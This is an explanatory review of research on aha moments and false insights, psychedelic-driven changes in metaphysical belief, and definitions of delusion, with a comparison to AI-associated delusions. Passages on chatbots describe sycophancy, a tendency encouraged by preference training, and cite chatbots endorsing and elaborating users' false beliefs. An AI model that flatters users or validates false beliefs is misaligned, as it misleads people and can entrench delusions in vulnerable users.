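# Feelings of Profound Insight from Psychedelics and AI Chatbots, and How the Resulting Beliefs Become Fixed

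## What is a feeling of insight, and why compare drugs with chatbots?

A feeling of insight, which psychologists also call an aha moment, is the sudden sense of having understood something true. It can come with the answer to a crossword clue or a vision of how the universe works, and the idea may be false. Psychedelic drugs can cause very strong feelings of this kind, and people sometimes come away with new beliefs about mind and reality. More recently, psychiatrists have described people who became certain of grandiose or paranoid ideas while talking with AI chatbots. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) discusses cases in which a chatbot endorsed and elaborated a false belief, sometimes for a user with no recorded history of severe mental illness.

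People can feel certain without having good reasons, and this matters for both drugs and chatbots. The American psychologist and philosopher William James described a clear case in *Lectures XVI and XVII* of *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He wrote that people who inhale diluted nitrous oxide seem to discover "depth beyond depth of truth". The truth slips away as they come round, and any words that remain turn out to be "the veriest nonsense", but they still feel that there had been a profound meaning. James knew more than one person who took the trance for a genuine revelation, and he admitted that he could not help giving his own experiences with the gas some metaphysical weight.

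### The feeling and its authority

Laboratory researchers mostly study the feeling of insight with puzzles. They ask participants to watch for an answer that arrives all at once, seems obvious and needs no checking. In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) investigated which parts of this experience matter most. Seventy students watched films of 37 magic tricks, tried to work out how the magician did each one, and rated every solution they proposed without learning whether it was right. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty were the core of the experience. The students also had false insights, which are feelings of insight about wrong ideas, but these were weaker on average than their insights about correct solutions.

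When people solve puzzles, a feeling of insight is a fairly good sign that the solution is right. Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Insight and the selection of ideas*, cite experiments in which about 92% of the solutions that came with an insight were correct. They propose that the feeling marks out an idea that fits what the person already knows, so that the person can act on it without laborious checking. If so, the feeling's reliability depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

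It may also depend on the kind of question. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded and rated their most creative idea each day for two weeks, then rated the ideas again six months later. The writers' average rating of their aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59 on a seven-point creativity scale, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. The researchers' explanation is that physicists can use existing knowledge to test an idea, because a physics problem usually has a right answer and a story does not. The ratings are people's opinions of their own ideas, not measures of truth, and the two groups also differed in age and sex. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about insights into questions that nobody can check.

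James gave mystical states four marks: they defy description, they pass quickly, they seem to happen to a person rather than by the person's will, and they have what he called a noetic quality. By this he meant that they resemble feelings but also seem, to those who have them, to be states of knowledge, "states of insight into depths of truth unplumbed by the discursive intellect". They also carry "a curious sense of authority for after-time". Unlike an ordinary aha moment, which comes with a particular answer, the noetic quality can be present when the person has no answer to state, as the nitrous oxide cases show. *Knowing and being known* (Fischman, 2022) applies James's description to psychedelic sessions, from which people report a kind of knowing that feels "realer than real".

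Some later researchers reject the scheme. *Documenting and defining emergent phenomenology* argues that none of the four marks holds up under scrutiny. It disputes the claim that such states pass quickly by noting that one rare Buddhist meditative state can last 90 minutes. The noetic quality is still useful here for describing what people report, whether or not it identifies mystical experiences.

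James thought a mystical state rightly has complete authority for the person who has had it, because it is as direct as anything the senses deliver, but that outsiders have no duty to accept it. He noted that the feeling has "no specific intellectual content whatever of its own" and is compatible with very different philosophies. He also saw the same sense of hidden importance in paranoia, with the same voices and missions in a darker form, and concluded that whatever comes from that region of the mind "must be sifted and tested". This is hard to reconcile with the authority he granted the mystic. People check what they see against touch, other people and what happens next, and someone who relies only on the directness of an experience has skipped those checks.

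### Conviction and evidence

Unearned conviction is confidence that exceeds what a person's evidence supports, whether or not the belief is true. Bayesian updating is the usual standard for how much support a piece of evidence gives. A person starts with a prior, the odds she gives the belief before seeing the new evidence. She multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. Suppose an amateur mathematician has written a proof, and one in a hundred such proofs is sound. Her prior odds are 1 to 99. She shows the proof to an expert who approves 80% of sound proofs and 4% of faulty ones. If the expert approves, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.04, or 20, and the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If she instead shows it to a friend who praises every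 proof, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 99 however warm the praise. If she comes away from the friend 90% sure, nearly all of that confidence is unearned, even if the proof later turns out to be sound.

The arithmetic is much harder for metaphysical beliefs, which concern the basic nature of reality, mind or free will. Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics and Consciousness*, set out the main positions on consciousness. Materialists (often called physicalists) hold that conscious experience is identical to states of the brain, dualists that it is distinct from matter, and panpsychists that all matter is in some way conscious. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much likelier a vivid vision of a conscious universe is if panpsychism is true than if it is false. Yaden and colleagues doubt that psychedelics can, at present, help to decide between the theories, though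 they accept that the drugs may change what people believe about them. A person who becomes certain of panpsychism during a drug session may therefore be right but still lack good grounds for that certainty.

### What a psychedelic does and what a chatbot does

The word "psychedelic" comes from Greek words for "mind" and "manifesting". The classic psychedelics include LSD, mescaline, DMT and psilocybin, the compound in "magic" mushrooms. They act mainly by activating the 5-HT2A receptor, a protein on nerve cells that normally responds to the brain's own serotonin. *The Role of Psychedelics in the Treatment of Substance Use Disorders* distinguishes them from ketamine, which mainly blocks a different receptor, and from MDMA, which has stimulant as well as hallucinogenic effects. *Psychedelic Therapies for Comorbid Major Depressive Disorder and Chronic Pain* reports that the effects of psilocybin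 taken by mouth last about four to six hours, those of LSD eight to twelve hours, and those of DMT injected into a vein 20 to 30 minutes.

A chatbot affects its user through words, which it generates with a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict which piece of text comes next. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, instructions from the company that runs the service and, in many products, notes saved from previous chats. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. Many current chatbots also generate working text or search the web before they answer, and that material becomes part of the model's input.

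Chatting does not ordinarily change the model itself. Apart from some randomness in the choice of tokens, the two-hundredth reply differs from the first because the model is responding to all the text in between. If a user has treated a theory as established for a hundred messages, and the chatbot's replies have done the same, the next reply continues a text that treats it as established. A new chat with no saved notes would start without that text.

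Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user whatever the facts, and ordinary training methods encourage it. A model that has only learned to predict text is not yet a dependable assistant, so developers train it further on people's judgements. In one common method, raters choose the better of two replies to the same message. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted scores. They can use ordinary users' approval clicks in much the same way. The score measures approval as a stand-in for quality, but a rater who cannot check a piece of physics can still tell whether the reply was encouraging. If raters favour agreement even slightly more often than the facts justify, training pushes the chatbot toward agreement, though no one intended it. Developers also train against sycophancy,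 and chatbots differ in how much of it remains. In the earlier example, the more readily a chatbot praises faulty proofs, the closer the likelihood ratio of its praise is to 1.

### Delusions and their neighbours

Psychiatrists use the word "delusion" more narrowly than most people do. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions in its chapter *Schizophrenia Spectrum and Other Psychotic Disorders* as fixed beliefs that a person does not revise when faced with evidence against them. This definition does not require the belief to be false. A longer definition elsewhere in the manual, which *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* quotes, requires the belief to be false and not ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture. The *Delusion* entry in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, describes a belief that is "demonstrably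 untrue or not shared by others", that the person holds firmly, and that contrary evidence shifts only briefly or not at all. The entry excludes articles of religious faith.

Falsity is a poor test of delusion. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* points out that a man who finds proof of secret surveillance in every trivial event may, by coincidence, really be under surveillance. The problem is how his belief relates to his evidence. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* quotes a definition from McKay, Langdon and Coltheart that builds on this, in which the deluded person holds a belief with a firmness "utterly unwarranted by the evidence at hand" and in a way that endangers daily functioning. That is close to unearned conviction with harm added. The person cannot be expected to notice the problem, because, according to *Understanding delusions*, a delusion is simply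 a belief to the person who holds it.

An invented example shows how a delusion differs from an unusual belief and an overvalued idea. A woman comes to think that the digits of pi contain a coded message. If she finds the idea plausible but would drop it after a failed test, she has an unusual belief. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* notes that forming beliefs at odds with the evidence is common. If she spends every evening on the code and neglects her friends, but can admit that she may be mistaken, she has an overvalued idea as described in ICD-11's *MB26.6 Overvalued ideas* (2025). If she stays convinced no matter how often she is shown evidence such as a statistician using the same method to find messages in random digits, her belief has become a delusion.

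These distinctions are less firm than the example suggests. DSM-5 counts an idea as overvalued only if others in the person's culture do not share it, and *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* (2020) objects that this departs from the concept the German neuropsychiatrist Carl Wernicke introduced in 1892. According to the DSM-5 chapter, clinicians also sometimes find it hard to tell a delusion from a strongly held idea.

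Psychosis includes more than delusions. The DSM-5 chapter on psychotic disorders also lists hallucinations, disorganised thinking, grossly disorganised or abnormal movement, and "negative" symptoms such as reduced emotional expression. A person can have delusions without any of these other symptoms, and if the delusions last a month or more, the diagnosis may be delusional disorder. The popular phrase "AI psychosis" is therefore too broad. A more exact term is "AI-associated delusion", which means a delusion that emerges or worsens alongside chatbot use, without implying that the chatbot caused it.

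### The comparison as four claims

A drug that binds to receptors and a program that produces text have little in common as causes, so any likeness has to lie in what happens to the person's beliefs. *Restructuring insight*, a review by Tulver, Kaup and colleagues, offers some precedent by comparing insight across problem-solving, meditation, psychotherapy, delusions and psychedelic states, looking for both common features and differences. Pollak and colleagues extend the comparison to chatbots. They treat a chatbot's replies as testimony, which listeners weigh by how much they trust the speaker, and suggest that a chatbot's persona, memory and warmth may increase that weight, as "a kind of virtual psychopharmacology". This is a hypothesis, and it helps to break the argument into claims that can be tested separately.

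1. A feeling of insight can attach to a false idea.
2. Such feelings move beliefs: they make people more confident of an idea than their evidence warrants.
3. Some conditions produce these feelings in strength, and the beliefs that people form under them last. Psychedelic sessions are the main candidate.
4. Long conversations with a chatbot are another such condition.

The fourth claim could fail even if the other three hold and every reported case is genuine. A chatbot might raise a user's confidence just by agreeing repeatedly over hundreds of messages, without the user ever having a sudden feeling of understanding. Or a developing illness might cause both the strange belief and the long nights of chatting. In either case, AI-associated delusions would still need explaining, but research on psychedelics would be much less useful for explaining them.

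## Can a feeling of insight make an unrelated claim seem true?

Stories of discovery are poor evidence that insights are reliable, because people retell the insights that worked and leave out the ones that didn't. The psychologist Carola Salvi raised this problem in Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) addressed it by counting every solution in four experiments with word and picture puzzles. Participants marked each solution as an insight or as the result of step-by-step analysis. The 92% figure given earlier comes from these experiments. Big Think's *'A-ha!' Moments vs. Analysis* reports one comparison in which 93.7% of the insight solutions were correct, against 78.3% of the analytic ones.

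Part of this advantage may come from the 15-second time limit. When time runs out, someone working through the possibilities has a partly tested answer and can submit it as a guess, whereas an insight arrives complete or not at all. Salvi and colleagues favour this explanation, and they found that analytic solving led to relatively more wrong answers and fewer timeouts.

On harder puzzles, the feeling of insight is still informative but much less trustworthy. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports results from more than 400 people on three kinds of word puzzle. On the kind with the lowest scores, insight solutions were twice as likely to be correct as analytic ones (38% against 19%), but most were still wrong.

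The advantage shrinks further when a task has no single right answer. McGuinness and colleagues followed their diary study with an experiment in which 100 people did two tasks. In one, they looked for a word that goes with three others (cottage, Swiss and cake give "cheese"). In the other, they invented unusual uses for things like a brick. The strength of the insight accounted for about 35% of the variation in correctness on the word puzzles, but only 3% of the variation in independent judges' ratings of how creative the uses were. For each extra point of insight on an 11-point scale, people rated their own ideas 0.27 points higher, while the judges rated them 0.08 points higher.

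### The Eureka heuristic

*The Eureka Heuristic* (Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, 2018) proposes that people use the feeling of insight as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that gives a quick judgement in place of a full examination. Much of solving a puzzle happens outside awareness, so when the answer appears, the person cannot retrace and check the steps that led to it. On this theory, the feeling replaces the check by signalling how well the idea fits existing knowledge, much as hunger signals the body's need for food without requiring any knowledge of digestion. In support, the 2023 review by Laukkonen and colleagues cites an experiment in which people squeezed a grip-strength meter whenever they had an aha moment. They unintentionally squeezed harder when the insight was more intense, and harder squeezes tended to go with correct answers.

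The feeling of insight might instead be a by-product of solving a problem and have no effect on what the person later believes. Correlations between the feeling and correct answers are consistent with either view. Webb, Little and Cropper acknowledge a related difficulty in *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (2016): their data could not separate the feeling of insight from the kind of thinking that produces it.

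Errors are better evidence of whether people rely on the feeling. If they do, it should mislead them when their background knowledge suggests the wrong answer, and when one thing causes the feeling but they attribute it to another.

### Insights about wrong answers

In the magic-trick experiment, Danek and Wiley had students rate the strength of each aha from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 66.5 for correct solutions and 52.3 for wrong ones. The students were also more certain of their correct solutions (70.6 against 56.1). The feelings also differed slightly, with relief helping to predict a strong aha only for correct solutions and surprise only for wrong ones.

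These averages don't help much in judging a single idea. Of the 1,124 wrong solutions, 417 came with a stronger aha than the average correct solution. There were only 654 correct solutions. If about half of them also scored above their own average, a student with an aha that strong was slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, distinguish whether correct answers get higher aha ratings from whether an aha makes an answer more likely to be correct. If a task is hard enough, correct answers can come with stronger ahas on average even though most ahas come with wrong answers. Some of the wrong solutions with strong ahas were partly right, however, because the raters counted a solution as wrong if it lacked a key element of the trick.

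Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, set out to produce false insights. They gave 150 students lists of ten related words to memorise, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and followed each list with four anagrams. One of the four was a trap, such as the letters of "endanger" arranged to resemble "gardener", which differs by one letter. The other three were anagrams of a word from the list, an unlisted word on the same theme and an unrelated word. Students gave a wrong answer accompanied by an aha moment on 37% of the traps, compared with 7% to 9% of each of the other kinds.

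A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the themed list and the lookalike letters separately and together. The rate of false insights was 24% when people had both. It was 12% with the themed list and randomly scrambled letters, 7% with the lookalike letters after a list of random words, and 9% with neither. Only the combination reliably raised the rate, so people needed both an expectation and something that seemed to fulfil it. In both experiments, people rated their false insights slightly weaker than their true ones (5.43 against 6.06 out of ten in the second).

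However, these rates depend on both how often people answered wrongly and how often a wrong answer came with an aha. A trap that produces more wrong answers will therefore raise the rates even if it doesn't make a wrong answer feel more convincing. Participants may also have reasoned that "gardener" was a likely answer because the list was about gardening. Grimmer and colleagues doubt this because they think deliberate inference would not have felt like an aha, but their argument relies on people reporting the difference accurately.

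In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, Ammalainen and Moroshkina (2022) gave people anagrams with picture hints they could not consciously identify. Participants gave lower ratings of aha and certainty to solutions that followed false hints than to those that followed true ones. In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found that warning people in detail beforehand reduced false insights but did not eliminate them.

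### From an anagram to a claim about the world

"Gardener" was an answer to the puzzle that produced the feeling. Other experiments tested whether the feeling could make a claim seem true even when the puzzle did nothing to support it. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) first showed 300 people statements about mundane facts, each with one word scrambled. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, gives the example "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". Unscrambling the word gives "Indonesia" but provides no evidence about who governs the islands, which belong to Australia.

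Each person saw 26 statements, half of them false, and had 20 seconds for each anagram. They solved about 60% of the anagrams and reported an aha on 39% of the trials. They rated both true and false statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and truer still when solving it had brought an aha. The effect size for the ahas was d = 0.63, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

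In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) then wrote 15 claims that nobody can settle by looking them up, including "It is useless to pursue justice" and "People's core qualities are fixed". In one trial, participants saw "Free will is a powerful ____" with the letters "oinliusl" underneath, and had 15 seconds to type the missing word. The next page showed the completed sentence, "Free will is a powerful illusion", whether or not they had found the word. They rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true) and only then reported whether solving the anagram had brought an aha moment. A control group rated the same sentences without anagrams.

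Ratings averaged 7.21 on trials with an aha and 6.35 on trials without one (d = 0.23). The researchers recruited 3,000 people and kept the second 1,500 for a replication, in which the averages were 7.34 and 6.52 (d = 0.25). The difference also held among correctly solved anagrams alone, so it was not only due to whether people solved the anagram.

The second experiment tested whether the timing mattered. One group did the task much as before, with a hint for the anagram. Another group solved the anagram with the hint before seeing the claim, waited ten seconds, and then read and rated it. The average rating was 6.94 without the delay and 5.98 with it. Two further groups provided baselines. One rated each claim and then unscrambled a word from a different claim, and the other rated all the claims before seeing any anagrams. Their averages were 5.97 and 5.90, so after the delay, solving the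 anagram no longer raised the ratings.

### How much of this is the aha?

Here are the averages from the worldview experiments, side by side. For the second experiment, the "no anagram yet" figure comes from the group that rated every claim before seeing any anagrams.

| Sample | No anagram yet | Anagram, no aha | Anagram with aha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first 1,500 people | 5.75 | 6.35 | 7.21 |
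| Experiment 1, replication | 6.22 | 6.52 | 7.34 |
| Experiment 2, anagram and claim together | 5.90 | 6.60 | 7.54 |
| Experiment 2, ten-second delay | 5.90 | 6.02 | 6.20 |

Completing a sentence raised its rating even when the person had no aha. In the second experiment, the gap between the main group and the delay group was 0.58 points on trials without an aha, more than half of the overall gap of 0.96. Something else about the task must have raised the ratings, perhaps the extra attention to the sentence or curiosity about the missing word. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that ease of processing cannot be the whole explanation, because people rated claims with solved anagrams higher when they also had an aha. But easier anagrams may be more likely to bring an aha.

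A more serious problem is that the researchers could assign people to anagrams but could not control who had an aha. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find "oinliusl" easier to unscramble and so be more likely to solve it suddenly. The prior belief would then explain both the aha and the high rating. The delay does not rule this out. People in the delay group solved the anagram without seeing the sentence, so their opinions about free will could not help them, and the link between aha and rating would disappear on this account too. The researchers did check that the most believed claims came with about as many ahas as the least believed, but this compares claims rather than people with different beliefs. A better test would pair each claim with an anagram of an unrelated word.

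The comparison between groups avoids this problem if the groups were alike to begin with, which is doubtful in the first experiment. The researchers excluded anyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who reported an aha on none or all of the trials. These rules could remove people only from the anagram group, and in the first sample they removed about 250, leaving 443 to compare with 807 controls. Those who remained could solve some anagrams and sometimes felt an aha, and they may already have been more inclined to agree with bold statements. Comparing each person's own trials avoids this imbalance but still leaves out everyone who never had an aha.

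The second experiment made the four groups more equal in difficulty and size, but its numbers are hard to follow. The researchers recruited 1,564 people and analysed 676. The main text accounts for only 329 of the 888 people not analysed, and the four group sizes it gives add up to 559, not 676.

The statistical support for the effect of the delay is also mixed. Across all trials, the aha affected ratings significantly more in the main group than in the delay group. When the researchers looked only at correctly solved anagrams, which better separates the feeling from the success, this difference in effect was not significant (interaction p = 0.32). The aha still had a significant effect in the main group but not in the delay group. That is not enough to show that the two effects differ, because the effect in the delay group may have been too small to detect.

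Even at face value, the shift is modest. The midpoint of the scale is 6.5, and in the first sample the average rating was just on the false side without an aha and slightly on the true side with one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.23 means that a rating from a trial with an aha would be higher than one from a trial without an aha about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The experiments also don't show how long the nudge lasts. Participants rated each claim within seconds of the anagram, and nobody asked them again the next day. The ten-second delay came before they saw the claim, so it tested only how long the feeling can still influence a new idea. Rating the claim "Free will is a powerful illusion" is also different from holding a worldview, which a person would defend in an argument or act on. In PsyPost's *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase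 the perceived veracity* (2022), Laukkonen said it was not yet known to what extent the effect occurs outside the laboratory.

The effect could be larger for the insights that matter to people, which are about the belief itself and may come one after another. Solving an anagram gives only a mild aha, unrelated to the claim beside it. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the philosopher Rob Sips, who described an "accelerating stream" of ahas during his psychosis that undermined his whole picture of the world. They also quote the mathematician John Nash, who took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they came to him in the same way as his mathematical ones. Both men described ahas that felt like reasons to believe, but psychosis might have produced the feelings and the beliefs together, and we can't tell from either account which came first.

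## Do psychedelic experiences change beliefs about reality, and for how long?

The anagram experiments measured a small rise in agreement a few seconds after a mild aha moment. A psychedelic session is far more intense, and researchers have followed people for months afterwards. An ideal study would record people's beliefs in advance, decide at random who gets the drug, keep participants unaware of what they took, and ask about their beliefs again much later. Keeping them unaware is nearly impossible, because most people can tell when they have had a strong dose. Most of the evidence also lacks random assignment, because it comes from surveys of people who chose to take the drug.

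### Before and after a ceremony

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who planned to attend a ceremony or other guided session with a drug such as ayahuasca, psilocybin or LSD. Participants rated 13 statements about reality one week before the session, then four weeks and six months after it. Answers to nine of the statements were correlated, so the researchers combined them into one score for "non-physicalist" beliefs. The score rose if participants agreed with dualism, panpsychism or the existence of another realm that people can visit, and fell if they agreed that the mind has "an entirely material explanation".

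Although 866 people completed the survey, the comparisons over time cover only 122 of them. Their average score had moved away from physicalism at four weeks (d = 0.33) and at six months (d = 0.46). Among 53 people taking a psychedelic for the first time, the shifts were larger (d = 0.53 and d = 0.73).

In this study, d is the average change divided by the spread of the changes, not the spread of the scores, so it measures how consistently people's beliefs shifted, not how far. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.46 means that about 68% of people moved away from physicalism and 32% moved toward it. The average change was modest, with reported ranges centred on 0.26 at four weeks and 0.36 at six months. If the score is an average of seven-point ratings, those are shifts of roughly a quarter and a third of a point.

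Some of this movement may have been a loss of certainty rather than a new conviction. Timmermann and colleagues sorted people by whether they most strongly endorsed materialism, dualism or idealism (the view that reality is fundamentally mental). More than half of the materialists had left that group after the ceremony, but some had moved to a "none or mixed" group rather than to dualism. Many dualists (37%) also no longer had a clear preference. Part of this change would happen without any drug, because answers vary from day to day and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. But people who had been neutral on panpsychism did tend to become believers.

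The survey had no comparison group of people who didn't attend a retreat. Someone who books an ayahuasca retreat may already be reading about spirit worlds and moving away from physicalism, and might have continued without the retreat. Some participants also attended more than one ceremony, so the six-month result does not show how long the effect of a single session lasts.

Fatalism, the belief that fate settles what happens to people, had risen at four weeks (d = 0.25), but the rise was gone at six months. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that new beliefs need support from a person's surroundings. Books, art and conversation about psychedelics often describe other realms and conscious universes but mention fate less, so people would keep hearing about those ideas but not about fate. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure what participants read or whom they talked to. It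 also does not easily explain why first-time users' fatalism was still raised at six months (d = 0.39), since there is no obvious reason they would have heard more about fate than anyone else.

### Beliefs recalled years later

Researchers find much larger changes when they ask people to remember what they used to believe. *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022) surveyed 1,606 people who said a psychedelic had changed their beliefs. Each person chose the experience that had changed them most, which had happened about eight years earlier on average. They then rated what they had believed before and soon after it, and what they believed at the time of the survey.

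The share of respondents who agreed that plants can have conscious experience rose from 26% before the psychedelic experience to 61% after it, and was 64% at the time of the survey. The share rose from 33% to 57% for insects and from 3% to 15% for man-made objects such as chairs. Agreement that the universe is conscious rose from 34% to 80%. Belief in free will and in superstitions such as unlucky black cats hardly changed, so respondents did not just report more belief in everything.

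These figures cannot show how often psychedelics change beliefs, because the survey was only for people who thought theirs had changed. *Learning from boundlessness*, a 2026 study in which 72% ticked "shift in metaphysical beliefs", has the same problem because it studied people who reported a psychedelic transformation.

Memory is a second source of distortion. In the survey by Nayak and Griffiths, only 80% of respondents recalled agreeing, before the experience, that they themselves were capable of conscious experience, compared with 97% afterwards. People who see an experience as a turning point probably exaggerate the change by giving their former selves lower ratings on everything, since it is hard to believe that one adult in five had doubted being conscious. The ratings for "now" may be accurate, but they do not show that the beliefs lasted eight years, because nobody recorded those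 beliefs at the start.

### A survey that found little change

*Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (Nayak, White and colleagues, 2024) avoided both problems. The researchers used advertisements that did not mention beliefs to recruit people who were about to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. Participants answered questions before the session, two to four weeks after it, and two to three months after it. The analysis included only people who had answered at every stage, which left 657 for the questions on religious belief, 623 for those on metaphysics and 255 for those on which things have minds.

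Religious belief barely changed. Before the session, 46.1% said they believed in God or some other higher power, and 46.6% said so two to three months later. The share of atheists and other non-believers went from 24.4% to 25.4%. By contrast, in an earlier retrospective survey that Nayak and colleagues describe, the share of non-believers fell from 36% to 13%. *Navigating groundlessness*, an interview study of people distressed by such changes, cites another study in which half of the atheists who had taken DMT said they were no longer atheists.

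Belief in materialism, dualism and idealism did not change significantly either. On a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), the average rating for materialism was −1.07 before the session and −1.05 at the last follow-up. Belief in determinism, the view that everything had to happen exactly as it did, rose slightly from −0.07 to 0.15.

Participants attributed consciousness to more things. The average rating for insects rose from 0.85 to 1.38, for fungi from 0.67 to 1.11 and for plants from 0.64 to 0.95. The ratings for rocks and man-made objects rose a little but stayed below zero, so on average people still disagreed that these could be conscious. Participants did not rate artificial intelligence. Nayak and colleagues mention "a robot" in passing as an example of a man-made object, but the statement participants rated gave chairs and buildings as examples.

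This survey also lacked a comparison group. Answering questions about the minds of ants might itself make people take the idea more seriously, which could explain some of the rise.

### Why the surveys disagree

Two surveys questioned people before and after they took a psychedelic. Their results seem to conflict, but several differences between the surveys could explain why.

| | Timmermann and colleagues | Nayak and colleagues |
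|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 866 | 7,989 |
| People compared over time on metaphysics | 122 | 623 |
| First-time users among them | about 43% | 13–14% |
| Setting | ceremonies and other guided sessions | 2–4% in ceremonies |
| Statements about metaphysics | nine, combined into one score | four, analysed one by one |
| Last follow-up | six months | two to three months |

Previous experience with psychedelics may matter most. In the ceremony survey, first-time users shifted by about 0.44 at four weeks and 0.58 at six months, compared with 0.26 and 0.36 overall. If the 53 first-timers were among the 122, the other 69 people shifted by only about 0.1 and 0.2, and experienced users in the two surveys would look fairly similar. Nayak and colleagues also found some signs of greater change in first-time users, who became less materialist and much more inclined to agree that the universe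 is conscious. But they found no move toward religious belief in this group, and if anything a slight move toward atheism.

The surveys also covered different beliefs. Only two of Nayak and colleagues' statements, on materialism and dualism, correspond to statements in the ceremony survey's combined score. They did not ask about visiting other realms, the statement most closely tied to that score. They also had no general statement of panpsychism, although a person who comes to think that plants and the universe are conscious has moved some way toward it. "Little or no metaphysical change" is therefore too broad a summary of their results. The clearest conflict is over belief in dualism, which increased in the ceremony survey but not in theirs.

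People who are not philosophers may also read metaphysical statements loosely. In *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024) asked people who had used psychedelics about 42 metaphysical statements. Those who agreed that "Nothing exists outside mind" also tended to agree that "Mind and matter are distinct aspects of reality", although the two are hard to reconcile if taken literally. Respondents may have been expressing a general spiritual outlook. If so, a score combining several statements could detect a change that any single statement would miss.

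Most participants in both surveys dropped out, leaving about 14% of the original sample in the ceremony comparison and about 8% in the other. If people who felt transformed were more willing to keep answering, dropout would exaggerate the changes in both surveys, which could help explain the positive result. Dropout would explain the negative result only if the people who changed most had left.

Finally, people at ceremonies are with guides and other participants who may share a view of what the drug reveals. The later survey found no difference in belief change between settings, but so few people had attended ceremonies that it could easily have missed a difference.

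### What randomised trials add

Timmermann and colleagues added five of their statements to a randomized trial for depression, since random assignment should keep the groups from differing in how far their beliefs were already drifting. Thirty patients received two 25 mg doses of psilocybin and a daily placebo. Another 29 received two 1 mg doses, intended as a control, and daily escitalopram, an antidepressant. After six weeks, the psilocybin group had moved away from physicalism (d = 0.45), while the smaller shift in the escitalopram group (d = 0.2) was not significant.

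As with the ten-second delay in the anagram experiment, this is not enough to show that the two groups differed. The test that compared them directly gave p = 0.041, but it was one-tailed, meaning it counted only a difference in the predicted direction. The researchers had reason to predict the direction because they had seen the survey results. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Nayak and colleagues wrongly criticize the paper for not reporting a direct comparison, but the one it reports is weak evidence. They also point out that patients could probably tell which treatment they had received. Anyone who had heard that psilocybin is a spiritual drug might have changed their answers, or even their beliefs, for that reason.

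A newer trial had an inactive placebo and a longer follow-up. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 89 healthy volunteers who received either psilocybin (10 mg or 25 mg) or a placebo. On days 8 and 85, the volunteers rated how much various values had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to 2 (strongly increased). On day 85, both psilocybin groups reported increases in spirituality and in their search for meaning that were each about 0.4 points greater than the placebo group's. Religiousness did not change.

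This supports the idea that psilocybin makes people feel more spiritual for about three months, but it does not replicate the ceremony survey, because the volunteers did not answer a questionnaire about metaphysics. Someone can feel more spiritual without accepting any new claim about matter or mind. The volunteers also judged their own change in retrospect, probably knowing whether they had taken the drug, so they may have exaggerated it, as people can when they remember a turning point.

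### Revelation or company?

People's beliefs may change because they feel a powerful sense of revelation during the session and go on believing what it seemed to reveal. Timmermann and colleagues could examine this because participants rated their experience the day after the ceremony. They used a path analysis, a set of linked equations that estimates how far one measure predicts another, directly or through other measures. They expected vivid imagery, mystical-type experience and "emotional synchrony" (a sense of sharing the group's feelings) to predict beliefs at four weeks, after adjusting for beliefs before the ceremony.

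Emotional synchrony was the only significant predictor of belief change, so the researchers dropped the scores for imagery and mystical experience from the model. The effect of synchrony also depended on peer conformity, or how readily a person goes along with others, which participants had rated beforehand. Younger people and women tended to report more synchrony, as did people who felt at one with the group shortly before the session.

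The evidence does not show that people absorb their new beliefs from the group. Most importantly, nobody measured what the other people at the ceremonies believed, so the researchers could not check whether participants had moved toward the views of those around them. The analysis was also exploratory, and choosing predictors by how well they fit the data tends to overstate their effects. Finally, synchrony and mystical experience may overlap, since both can involve a feeling of merging with something larger, and when two predictors overlap, one can lose statistical significance and still be relevant.

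Other studies give mixed support to the idea of revelation. In the retrospective survey, people with higher mystical scores reported larger changes in belief, but in the 2024 survey, which recorded beliefs in advance, mystical scores did not predict change on any of the 15 measures. The difference may be due to method, because someone who remembers a session as the most important day of their life may rate both the experience and its consequences highly. That would produce a correlation even if the experience had not caused the change.

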